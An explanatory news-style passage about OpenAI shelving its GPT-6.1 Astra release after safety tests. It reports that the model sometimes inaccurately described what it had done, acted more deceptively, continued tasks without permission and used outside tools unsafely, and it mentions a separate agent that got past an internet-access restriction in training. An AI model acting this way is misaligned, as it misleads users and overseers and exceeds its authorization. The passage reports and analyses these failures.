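On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model inaccurately described what it had done, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in it than in its predecessor.

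According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

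The regression may have occurred because training penalized the model too lightly or too rarely for exceeding its authority, but OpenAI has not said so. The company plans to investigate the cause.

The reports also don't call this behaviour goal misgeneralization. It could have come from a flawed reward, or from safety training that didn't cover longer and more independent tasks.

The OpenAI agent that got past a restriction on internet access during training on 20 September was a different model, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points out, so that incident does not explain the decision either. OpenAI is better placed than outsiders to find the cause, because it can compare checkpoints to see when the model began to exceed its authority and which rewards it was receiving at the time.
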